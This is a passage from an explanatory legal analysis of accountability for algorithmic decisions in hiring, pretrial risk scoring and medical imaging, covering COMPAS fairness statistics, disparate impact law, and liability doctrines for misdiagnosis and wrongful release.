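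In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that administers the Act, issued guidance that favoured the applicants, suggesting that collecting data about people to train a scoring algorithm could be enough to bring a company under the Act. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the applicants have lost a useful authority, although the statute is unchanged. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether such old laws cover this technology. But Congress defined a consumer report by its content and use, not by the technology that produces it, which weakens the objection.

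The case is now in federal court in Northern California, where Judge Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled by around September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the Match Score is a consumer report or whether Eightfold did what the applicants allege.

### Telling a patient that AI was used

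A patient who doesn't know that the hospital used software to read her scan can't ask why it flagged the scan or failed to. Informed consent requires doctors to tell patients about a treatment's important risks and the reasonable alternatives. Some American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would tell the patient, and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know. A federal appeals court used the patient-based test in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), and the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar one in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

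In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Glenn Cohen found little support in American law for a general duty to tell patients that AI was used. Doctors do not normally tell patients which textbooks, colleagues and laboratory machines helped them reach a diagnosis. The argument for disclosure is stronger if the patient asks, or if the software plays an unusually large part in the decision.

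A patient might also draw on *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a jury hear that a surgeon had little experience with a difficult operation and that more experienced surgeons had better results. If a hospital replaces the second of two radiologists with software, the patient could argue that she faced a different risk and had an alternative. She would usually also have to show that a patient who knew this would have chosen differently and avoided the injury. This is difficult if the software is as accurate as the radiologist it replaced.

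Legislators can take a simpler approach and require disclosure. Since September 2025, Texas has required health practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. Patients can then ask about it, but this requirement does not specify how the doctor must answer.

If the classifier is a neural network, the doctor probably can't say why it flagged a particular area, and a heat map will not help much. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) points out that a heat map may show which area influenced the result but not what in that area mattered. A bright patch over a lung could reflect a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant feature of the image, and doctors tend to assume that the model relied on the feature they would have looked for.

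The doctor can still give a reason for her own decision. She might tell a woman that the software marked an area in her left breast, that about 8 in 100 women with such a mark turn out to have cancer, that she sees nothing clearly wrong there, and that an ultrasound would help settle the question at little risk. The woman can challenge each part of this by asking whether the 8 in 100 figure comes from women her age, requesting another radiologist's opinion or declining the ultrasound. To answer her, the doctor needs good test results for the software, which the hospital can demand from the developer without seeing the source code. The patients in *Lokken* also have to make their case without the source code.

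If the radiologist dismisses a mark and sends the woman home, the radiologist's own reason is the one that matters. A sentence in the file, such as "unchanged since the 2023 scan", would be enough for another doctor to check, and the radiologist can write it without knowing how the network works.

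## Can errors and discrimination be proved?

Even a truthful explanation of one decision cannot show whether the software makes more mistakes about black defendants than about white ones, or ranks women below equally good men. Proving either requires results for many people, a measure of error and a law under which the difference matters. The best-known study of a risk score had results for many people, but people still disagree about which measure of error it should have used.

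### COMPAS in Broward County

In 2016 ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, and ProPublica treated scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

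| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica drew attention to the false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. In Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It pointed to the last row of the table, where a higher-risk label was followed by a new arrest about equally often for both groups. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the data and also found no evidence that the scores predicted differently by race. ProPublica agreed that the labels were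 right about 60% of the time for both groups, but replied that the mistakes mainly affected black defendants.

Critics generally accepted ProPublica's error counts, as Hamilton observed in a law review article on the dispute, but disagreed about which percentage mattered. A judge assessing a defendant who scored 8 wants to know how often people with that score are arrested again, while a defendant who is not going to commit a crime wants to know how likely the software is to flag him anyway.

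### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these percentages are tied together by arithmetic. Call the share of a group who reoffend *p*, the base rate, and the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses the false negative rate (FNR). The tool correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. If the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6, every six correct flags come with four wrong ones, so the wrong flags equal the correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

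FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people. The groups differ only in their reoffending rates, which are 50% in the first and 40% in the second.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of these) | 975 | 780 |
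| Wrongly flagged | 650 | 520 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Nobody has treated the groups differently in this example, and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group. The gap follows from the difference in base rates. Unless the tool's predictions were perfect, a developer could remove the gap only by giving up equal predictive values or by missing about 57% of reoffenders in the first group instead of 35%.

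The gap in error rates can still cause harm when a higher-risk label brings a heavier penalty. Chouldechova also calculated that if the label in Broward had meant 30 extra days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would have served about 13 extra days on average, compared with about 7 for their white counterparts. If the label had brought a free bus pass to court, the same error rates would have favoured black defendants. The fairness of the score therefore depends partly on the local rules for turning it into a decision.

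Northpointe's argument also depends on arrests being a fair measure of crime. If policing accounts for part of the difference between 51% and 39%, equal predictive values for arrest do not show that the predictions are equally accurate about crime. The data cannot separate the effect of policing from differences in offending.

When ProPublica compared the sexes, COMPAS also did worse for women on Northpointe's own measure. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of pretrial defendants, reported evidence that a widely used tool also treated Hispanic defendants unfairly.

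ProPublica's data also had errors. In a random sample of 400 cases, nearly 4% had mistakes in matching people to their records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that reporters had applied the two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders in the data. This made the reoffending rates and predictive values too high but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

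### Why the Constitution rarely reaches the gap

A black defendant who took these figures to court would probably lose an equal protection claim. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a written test for police recruits that black applicants failed much more often than white ones, because nobody had proved a discriminatory purpose. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for state jobs when almost all veterans were men. The legislators knew the law would mostly help men, but the Court held that a claimant must show they passed it at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

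COMPAS does not take race as an input, so the defendant would have to prove that the county adopted the tool, or kept it, because it flagged more black people. ProPublica's article would show that officials knew about the gap, but under *Feeney* knowledge is not enough. Better statistics might not help either. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court assumed that a careful study of race and death sentences in Georgia was valid, but it still upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence because the study did not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case.

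A county could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants, but this could cause it more legal trouble than ignoring the problem. It would be classifying people by race, which courts allow only for the most compelling reasons.

Justice Department regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act used to offer another route. They barred bodies that receive federal money from using methods with unjustified racial effects, although after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) only the government could enforce them. The department rescinded these provisions in December 2025, as noted in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel mainly about employment. State law may go further. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistics to challenge charges, convictions and sentences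 without proving intent, but it does not list bail decisions.

### An age limit in the software

Discrimination in hiring is easiest to prove when someone has written it into the software. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup. It alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that the software had rejected more than 200 qualified Americans as a result. The company turned down one applicant who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details.

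iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the claim. The evidence was unusually good, because the two applications differed in one fact and the alleged rule used that fact directly.

Most hiring software learns its rules from data, and developers normally remove dates of birth from it. The software may still use a proxy for age, such as an early graduation year or an old programming language. Even if an applicant found that her graduation year had lowered her score, the employer could say that it wanted recent training. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not in itself acting on age, although the two usually rise together. To prove disparate treatment, the applicant would need evidence that the employer used the proxy because it tracked age.

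### Testing language models with invented applicants

Researchers can repeat the two-application test on a far larger scale than an applicant could. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés, with names and qualifications assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower ones. At a given cut-off, these differences changed an applicant's chance of selection by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

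Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found larger gaps that generally favoured black candidates, so even the direction of the bias can vary. Companies have also replaced the models in both studies. A claimant therefore cannot assume that her employer's software behaves like the models in a published experiment. An expert would have to test the software's own model and instructions, which the employer and developer control.

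One experiment gives good reason not to presume that human review removes an algorithm's bias, even if an employer argues that a recruiter made the final choice and corrected it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, they followed that preference up to 90% of the time. However, the participants were not recruiters with their own jobs at stake.

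### From selection rates to a legal claim

Because motive is hard to prove, many applicants would do better with a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court recognised these claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required a high school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Both requirements kept out far more black workers than white ones. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991. A case now has up to three steps.

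The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The software described earlier advanced 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact. If three more women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.80.

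Courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. With 300 applicants, the difference of 9 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors, just under the two that courts often look for. With 3,000 applicants and the same percentages, it is more than five. The four-fifths rule can also miss a real difference. If software advanced 30% of men and 28% of women, the ratio would be 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold, and detecting the gap reliably would take about 8,000 applicants of each sex. A developer that serves hundreds of employers could detect it, but most of its customers could not.

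The applicant must also connect the gap to the software. If women make up 20% of a company's engineers, perhaps few women applied, or managers rejected them at interview. Records from before and after the software ranked applicants would separate these causes. The applicant might not be able to show which of a neural network's inputs caused the gap, but the 1991 law allows a court to treat a process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

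The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If its software deducts points for time out of work, as in Ana's case, the employer would need evidence that people with gaps do that job less well. The usual evidence is a validation study, which compares scores with later performance. Such a study has the selective labels problem because it covers only people the employer hired.

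Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact. For example, dropping the deduction for gaps might let 27% of women through without making the new staff any worse. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argued that such alternatives are common in machine learning, since developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. They thought developers should have to search for a less discriminatory model. An applicant could not easily do this herself without the employer's data.

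Older applicants have a weaker version of this claim. The federal age discrimination law allows an employer to defend a practice based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the law's disparate impact rule protects employees but not job applicants. This issue matters in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against a developer of hiring software.

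### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The EEOC then gave its staff until the end of September to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Applicants could still sue on their own, but they lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records at no charge to them.

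The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they held employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so pushed them to take race into account. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. On its reading:

- selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job, and an employer need show only that they reasonably serve a valid purpose;
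- the applicant must show, from the start of the case, that the specific practice caused the gap;
- her alternative must work just as well, including on cost.

The last of these would weaken the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a different ranking halves the gap between groups and lowers predicted performance by only 1%. If the groups were men and women, the employer could keep its original ranking because the alternative was slightly worse. (The opinion does not address age.)

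The opinion also makes it riskier to look for a fairer model. It describes even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. An employer that compares models before anyone applies has a better argument than New Haven, because nobody loses a place they had earned. But if it chose a model to narrow a racial gap, it could still be accused of intentional discrimination under the opinion's reasoning, even though Title VII can make it liable for refusing that model.

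The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) replies that only Congress and the courts can change the law, and that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* also notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The centre has the better argument about the statute's text, because in 1991 Congress deliberately put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour. The constitutional argument is more open, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact rule is consistent with equal protection. On this point the opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court narrowed a comparable rule in voting law.

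Agencies have acted on the opinion without waiting for a court. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the *Uniform Guidelines* from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods relate to the job. The EEOC sent its plan to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's timetable projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. That guidance had warned employers about the large racial effect that software can have when it filters out anyone with an arrest record.

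The EEOC also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports cover a company's employees, not the applicants its software turned away, so losing them would matter less to those applicants than it may seem. California's rule that employers keep data from automated hiring tools for four years is more useful as evidence.

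### When the employer has to explain the gap

European discrimination law gives claimants more help if the employer has all the records. In *Danfoss* (1989), women at a Danish company earned less than men on average under a pay system that nobody could understand. The CJEU held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what grounds. But a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her as part of the evidence for discrimination.

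A court in Bologna, Italy, applied similar reasoning to an algorithm on 31 December 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo had ranked its riders partly by how reliably they turned up for booked sessions, and higher-ranked riders could choose their hours first. The software did not distinguish riders who were on strike from those who had simply stayed at home. The court found indirect discrimination and awarded the unions that had sued €50,000. The unions won without seeing the source code because they only had to show that the ranking did not take account of why riders were absent. This approach works well for opaque software, but a claimant still needs some initial sign of unequal treatment, and a person who knows only that she got no interview may not have one.

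### Patients whose care cost less

The clearest proof of bias in medical software came from a hospital that let researchers examine its records. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that the hospital used to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

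Black patients, however, had cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had less access to care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that choosing equally sick patients would have raised the black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the developer changed the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%.

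The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both races, so it would have passed a test like Northpointe's. Researchers found the problem only because the hospital also had blood tests, blood pressure readings and diagnoses, which showed how ill each patient was. Courts have no comparable record of who committed crimes without being arrested.

### Unequal accuracy in reading scans

Software that reads scans can miss disease more often in some groups than in others. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested vision-language models on five chest X-ray datasets from around the world. The models failed to detect disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and the gaps were even larger for people in some overlapping groups, such as black women.

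An overall figure can hide unequal performance between groups. If a classifier detects 90% of cancers in nine-tenths of patients and 70% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 88%. A hospital may also have too few cases to detect the gap from its own records. Suppose it screens 1,000 black women in a year and six have cancer. If the software misses two of them, nobody can tell whether the software is faulty or the misses were due to chance. The developer can combine results from many hospitals, but that does not fully replace local testing. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, found that developers could correct unequal performance on the data they trained with, but the correction often failed at other hospitals.

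A patient harmed by such a gap could turn to Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under that section, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. Since May 2025 the regulation has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

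This rule is still in force. A federal court has struck down several other parts of the 2024 regulation, mostly about gender identity, but a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list 92.210 among them. Courts disagree about whether patients can sue under Section 1557 over unequal effects without proving intent.

The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs. It covers a mammogram classifier that also uses the patient's age, but arguably not one that takes only images, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to the latter. Inputs are a poor dividing line for neural networks, because a network may use race even though nobody entered it. *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which human experts cannot do.

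Hospitals may also lose one source of evidence. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required vendors of certified health record software to supply a "model card" for AI tools that describes the training data and how the vendor maintains the tool. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping this requirement, arguing that there was "no publicly available evidence" of benefits to patient care, as quoted by Healthcare Dive. The lack of evidence is not surprising, because the rule was less than a year old. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* gave August 2026 as the expected date for the final version. A hospital without a model card could still demand the tool's results for each group of patients before signing a contract, but a large hospital chain is more likely to get them than a rural clinic.

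## Who is liable for a wrong diagnosis or a wrong release?

Someone who proves that an algorithm made a serious mistake still has to find a person or organisation that is legally liable for it. A patient whose cancer was missed can try suing the doctor, the hospital and the developer. In the United States, the family of someone killed by a released defendant has almost nobody to sue, and a defendant whom a judge wrongly kept in jail has few more options.

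### A murder after pretrial release

June Rodgers's son Christian died in New Jersey, allegedly killed by a man whom a state court had released before trial only days earlier. She sued two state officials, as well as the PSA's "chief architect" and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which was responsible for the tool. The claims against the officials ended without prejudice, so she could have brought them again. Her claim against the foundation relied on New Jersey's product liability statute, which does not require proof of carelessness.

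In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of that claim because the PSA is not a product under the definition both sides accepted. Judge Krause gave two grounds. First, the foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, and Rodgers forfeited any challenge on this point by not disputing it in her briefs. Second, the PSA is a formula rather than tangible property or anything like it, and the definition does not cover information and ideas. The court added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech concerns.

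The ruling is weak authority because the judges marked it "not precedential" and were only predicting how New Jersey's supreme court would decide. Rodgers had also barely argued the point, since her brief treated the trial judge's use of *Holland v. Rosen*, the case about money bail, as the only issue. The first ground would not help a company that sells a tool such as COMPAS. The second might help, although the comparison with ideas fits a published table of points better than a program whose weights the court never sees.

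Rodgers would have had trouble even if the PSA were a product. The trial judge also held that she had not plausibly alleged that the PSA caused the death, a question the appeal court did not need to decide. She would have had to show that the bail judge would have detained the man if the tool had been sound. The murder alone could not show that the tool was defective, because even a good tool gives low scores to some people who go on to commit violent crimes.

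### Immunity for judges and officials

Rodgers did not sue the judge who released the man, and she would almost certainly have lost if she had. Judicial immunity protects American judges from damages claims over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised without holding a hearing, and the girl thought she was having her appendix removed. The Supreme Court ruled that the daughter could not sue the judge. The immunity does not cover non-judicial acts or acts entirely outside the court's jurisdiction, but bail decisions do not normally fall under either exception.

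The usual justification for judicial immunity is that judges should be able to decide without fear of being sued by the losing side. In bail cases, that fear would give them a reason to detain more people. Even if judges were liable for both mistaken releases and mistaken detentions, they would in practice pay damages mostly for releases, because a family can point to a crime that followed a release, but a man in jail cannot prove that he would have stayed out of trouble.

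Staff who calculate the score have a less certain claim to immunity. Courts have often given immunity to probation officers who write pre-sentence reports. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), however, the Supreme Court refused it to a court reporter who had failed to produce a trial transcript, because her job did not involve the kind of judgement that judges exercise. Adding up PSA points looks more like the reporter's work. A family could therefore argue that an employee who entered the wrong criminal record has no absolute immunity.

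They would then face other obstacles. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), a parolee with a record of sex offences killed a 15-year-old girl five months after his release. The Supreme Court upheld a California law that made officials immune from liability for release decisions. It also rejected her parents' federal claim because her death was too remote a consequence of his release. A murder within days of release is less remote, but *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private violence.

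These rules help explain why Rodgers's case became a product liability claim. A private foundation has no judicial immunity.

### Compensation for a wrongly detained defendant

A defendant who thinks a judge wrongly detained him can ask for another hearing or appeal, and he may be released if he succeeds. He is much less likely to win damages, because the judge is immune and prosecutors are generally immune for what they argue in court.

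A defendant's prospects of suing over a wrongful detention depend on how the mistake happened. In *Manuel v. City of Joliet* (2017), police had allegedly lied that a man's vitamin pills tested positive for an illegal drug, and he spent 48 days in jail. The Supreme Court allowed a Fourth Amendment claim over his detention even though a judge had approved it. An honest mistake is harder to turn into a constitutional claim. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), Texas authorities held a man for several days because his brother had used his identity, and the Court found no constitutional violation. A defendant whose risk score includes somebody else's conviction is closer to *Baker*, unless an official put it there deliberately.

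State law may allow a negligence claim over a clerical error if the state has waived its immunity for such claims. A defendant could also challenge the local grid that turned his score into a recommendation to detain him. To get damages from a county, he would have to show that the grid violated the Constitution and that it was the county's own policy, not the state court system's. American statutes that compensate wrongly convicted people generally do not cover people who were only detained before trial.

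European law is more generous to people who are wrongly detained. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives victims of unlawful detention an enforceable right to compensation. Germany goes further and generally pays €75 for each day of pretrial detention, plus financial losses, when the court acquits the defendant or the case is dropped. The defendant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

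Even under the German scheme, compensation does not depend on whether the prediction was right, so a detained man who would have come to every hearing gets nothing if the court convicts him.

### What a patient has to prove

A later scan or biopsy usually shows whether a diagnosis was wrong, so a patient at least has a known outcome to rely on. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Radiology payments averaged about $344,000 in recent cases.

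American and German law both require a patient to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In an American trial, each side normally hires its own medical experts and a jury chooses between them. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

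A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, though many American radiologists are independent contractors. It can also be liable for its own carelessness, for example in choosing or maintaining equipment. A patient suing the developer would usually claim that the software was defective, that its warnings were inadequate or that the developer was negligent. How these rules apply depends on what the software advised and what the doctor did.

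**The doctor follows wrong advice.** Suppose the software clears a woman's mammogram, the radiologist agrees, and another doctor finds a tumour a year later. To win against the radiologist, she has to show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour on the first scan. The software's mistake is no defence if the tumour was obvious, but missing a very faint one may not have been negligent.

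The patient must also show that the delay in diagnosis harmed her. Suppose an earlier diagnosis would have given her a 45% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 25%. If she dies, her family loses under the traditional American rule, because she would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. Many states instead allow compensation for the lost chance.

The patient would need evidence of a separate failure by the hospital to hold it liable, for example that it raised the software's threshold to reduce callbacks without testing the effect. One missed tumour would be weak evidence against the developer, because a classifier with 90% sensitivity misses 10 of every 100 cancers even when it works as described. She would have to show, for instance, that the software performed worse than the developer claimed, or that a feasible alternative design would have caught her tumour. She would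 also need to persuade the jury that the radiologist would have acted if the software had flagged the tumour.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, warns that opaque software makes causation hard to establish. Opacity does make it hard to find out why the software made an error, but an expert can still test parts of the causal question. If the hospital has kept the image and the developer has kept the version of the software that was used, the expert can rerun that version at a different threshold or run the image through another model.

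**The doctor rejects correct advice.** If the software marks the tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the patient still has to prove that a competent radiologist would have ordered more tests. The mark helps the patient because it is a dated record that the software detected something in that spot. But if only 8 in 100 marked women have cancer, a radiologist has to dismiss many marks, so dismissing one is not negligent in itself. A note of the radiologist's reason, made at the time, would be valuable evidence for either side.

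The hospital may be liable if it left radiologists too little time to examine the marks. The patient would normally have no claim against the developer, because its software was right in this case. She might have one if the software produced so many false alarms that radiologists predictably stopped looking at them.

**The doctor follows correct advice.** If the tumour is real and the radiologist reports it, there is no misdiagnosis. The woman could still suffer a complication of surgery, or be treated for a tumour that grew too slowly ever to hurt her. To win a claim, she would have to prove that the treatment was careless or that her doctor failed to tell her about an important risk or alternative. A hospital would be liable for careless treatment by its employees, regardless of the software's output. A developer would probably win if its software did no more than correctly detect the tumour.

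AI advice can also be good on average but depart from normal practice. Suppose software recommends a higher dose of a drug than the guidelines do, and the dose injures a particular patient. In a 2019 article, Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that because negligence law protects doctors who keep to standard care, it may discourage them from following AI advice that is better.

If the doctor never used an available system, the patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have used it and that it would have found the tumour. The second point may be fairly easy to prove if her stored scan can be run through the version available at the time.

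Whether a radiologist is liable for not using diagnostic software depends partly on how much weight the court gives to common practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a young woman lost much of her sight to glaucoma because her ophthalmologists, like others in their profession, did not routinely test patients under 40. Washington's supreme court held them liable anyway because the test was cheap and harmless. Most courts have been slower to overrule a whole profession, although Tacconelli and colleagues note that the law has generally moved away from strict reliance on custom. If the hospital never bought the software, the radiologist could not have used it, and the claim would be about the hospital's decision not to buy it. The developer is not liable if nobody used its software.

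### When federal device law blocks a claim

Federal law can also protect a developer whose software is a medical device, but not the doctor or hospital. The 1976 Medical Device Amendments bar states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones, and a jury verdict under state law can count as such a requirement.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, and the Supreme Court held that the patient could not claim that the device should have been safer than the FDA required. A patient can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements if state law imposes the same duty. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) allowed claims over a pacemaker that had gone through an easier review, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a new device is substantially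 equivalent to one already on sale.

Most AI diagnostic devices reach the market by the easier route, so *Lohr* usually allows a claim. The FDA required premarket approval for earlier software that detected signs of breast cancer, but in 2020 it moved such software into a lower-risk class. A patient might therefore be able to sue over the design of a newer program, which the FDA has examined less closely, but not over the design of one that received premarket approval.

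This rule has some logic, because the developer gets protection in return for a stricter review. The patient bears the loss if the review missed something. Software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device has had no such review, and the rule does not protect its developer.

### A heart screening in Alabama

Very few reported decisions apply any of these rules to AI diagnosis. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts say there are few established precedents in fields such as radiology. The closest reported decision is probably the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023), but the software in that case followed fixed protocols instead of learning from data.

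Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic offered up to 31 tests under a licence from HeartWise. Its staff sent the measurements to HeartWise, which used software to label each result normal or abnormal and sent back a report. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in substance that he had "a clean bill of health". Seventeen days later he collapsed and died of an irregular heartbeat caused by a congenital condition.

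His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise said that its program only screened patients and that the clinic's staff had full discretion over treatment. The trial judge ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision:

| | Negligence claim | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Revived |
| Clinic | Revived | Dismissal upheld |
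| Clinic's doctors | Revived | – |

The court revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors because nobody had properly put them before the trial judge, without finding that anyone had been negligent. It revived the fraud claim against HeartWise because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had reasonably relied on what the company said about its program. HeartWise had promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

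*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that HeartWise escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The article omits the fraud claim, which is more useful to patients. A developer may defeat a negligence claim by pointing to the doctor but still have to answer for its advertising. A fraud claim would not help a woman who had never heard of the classifier her hospital used.

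### How mock jurors judge radiologists

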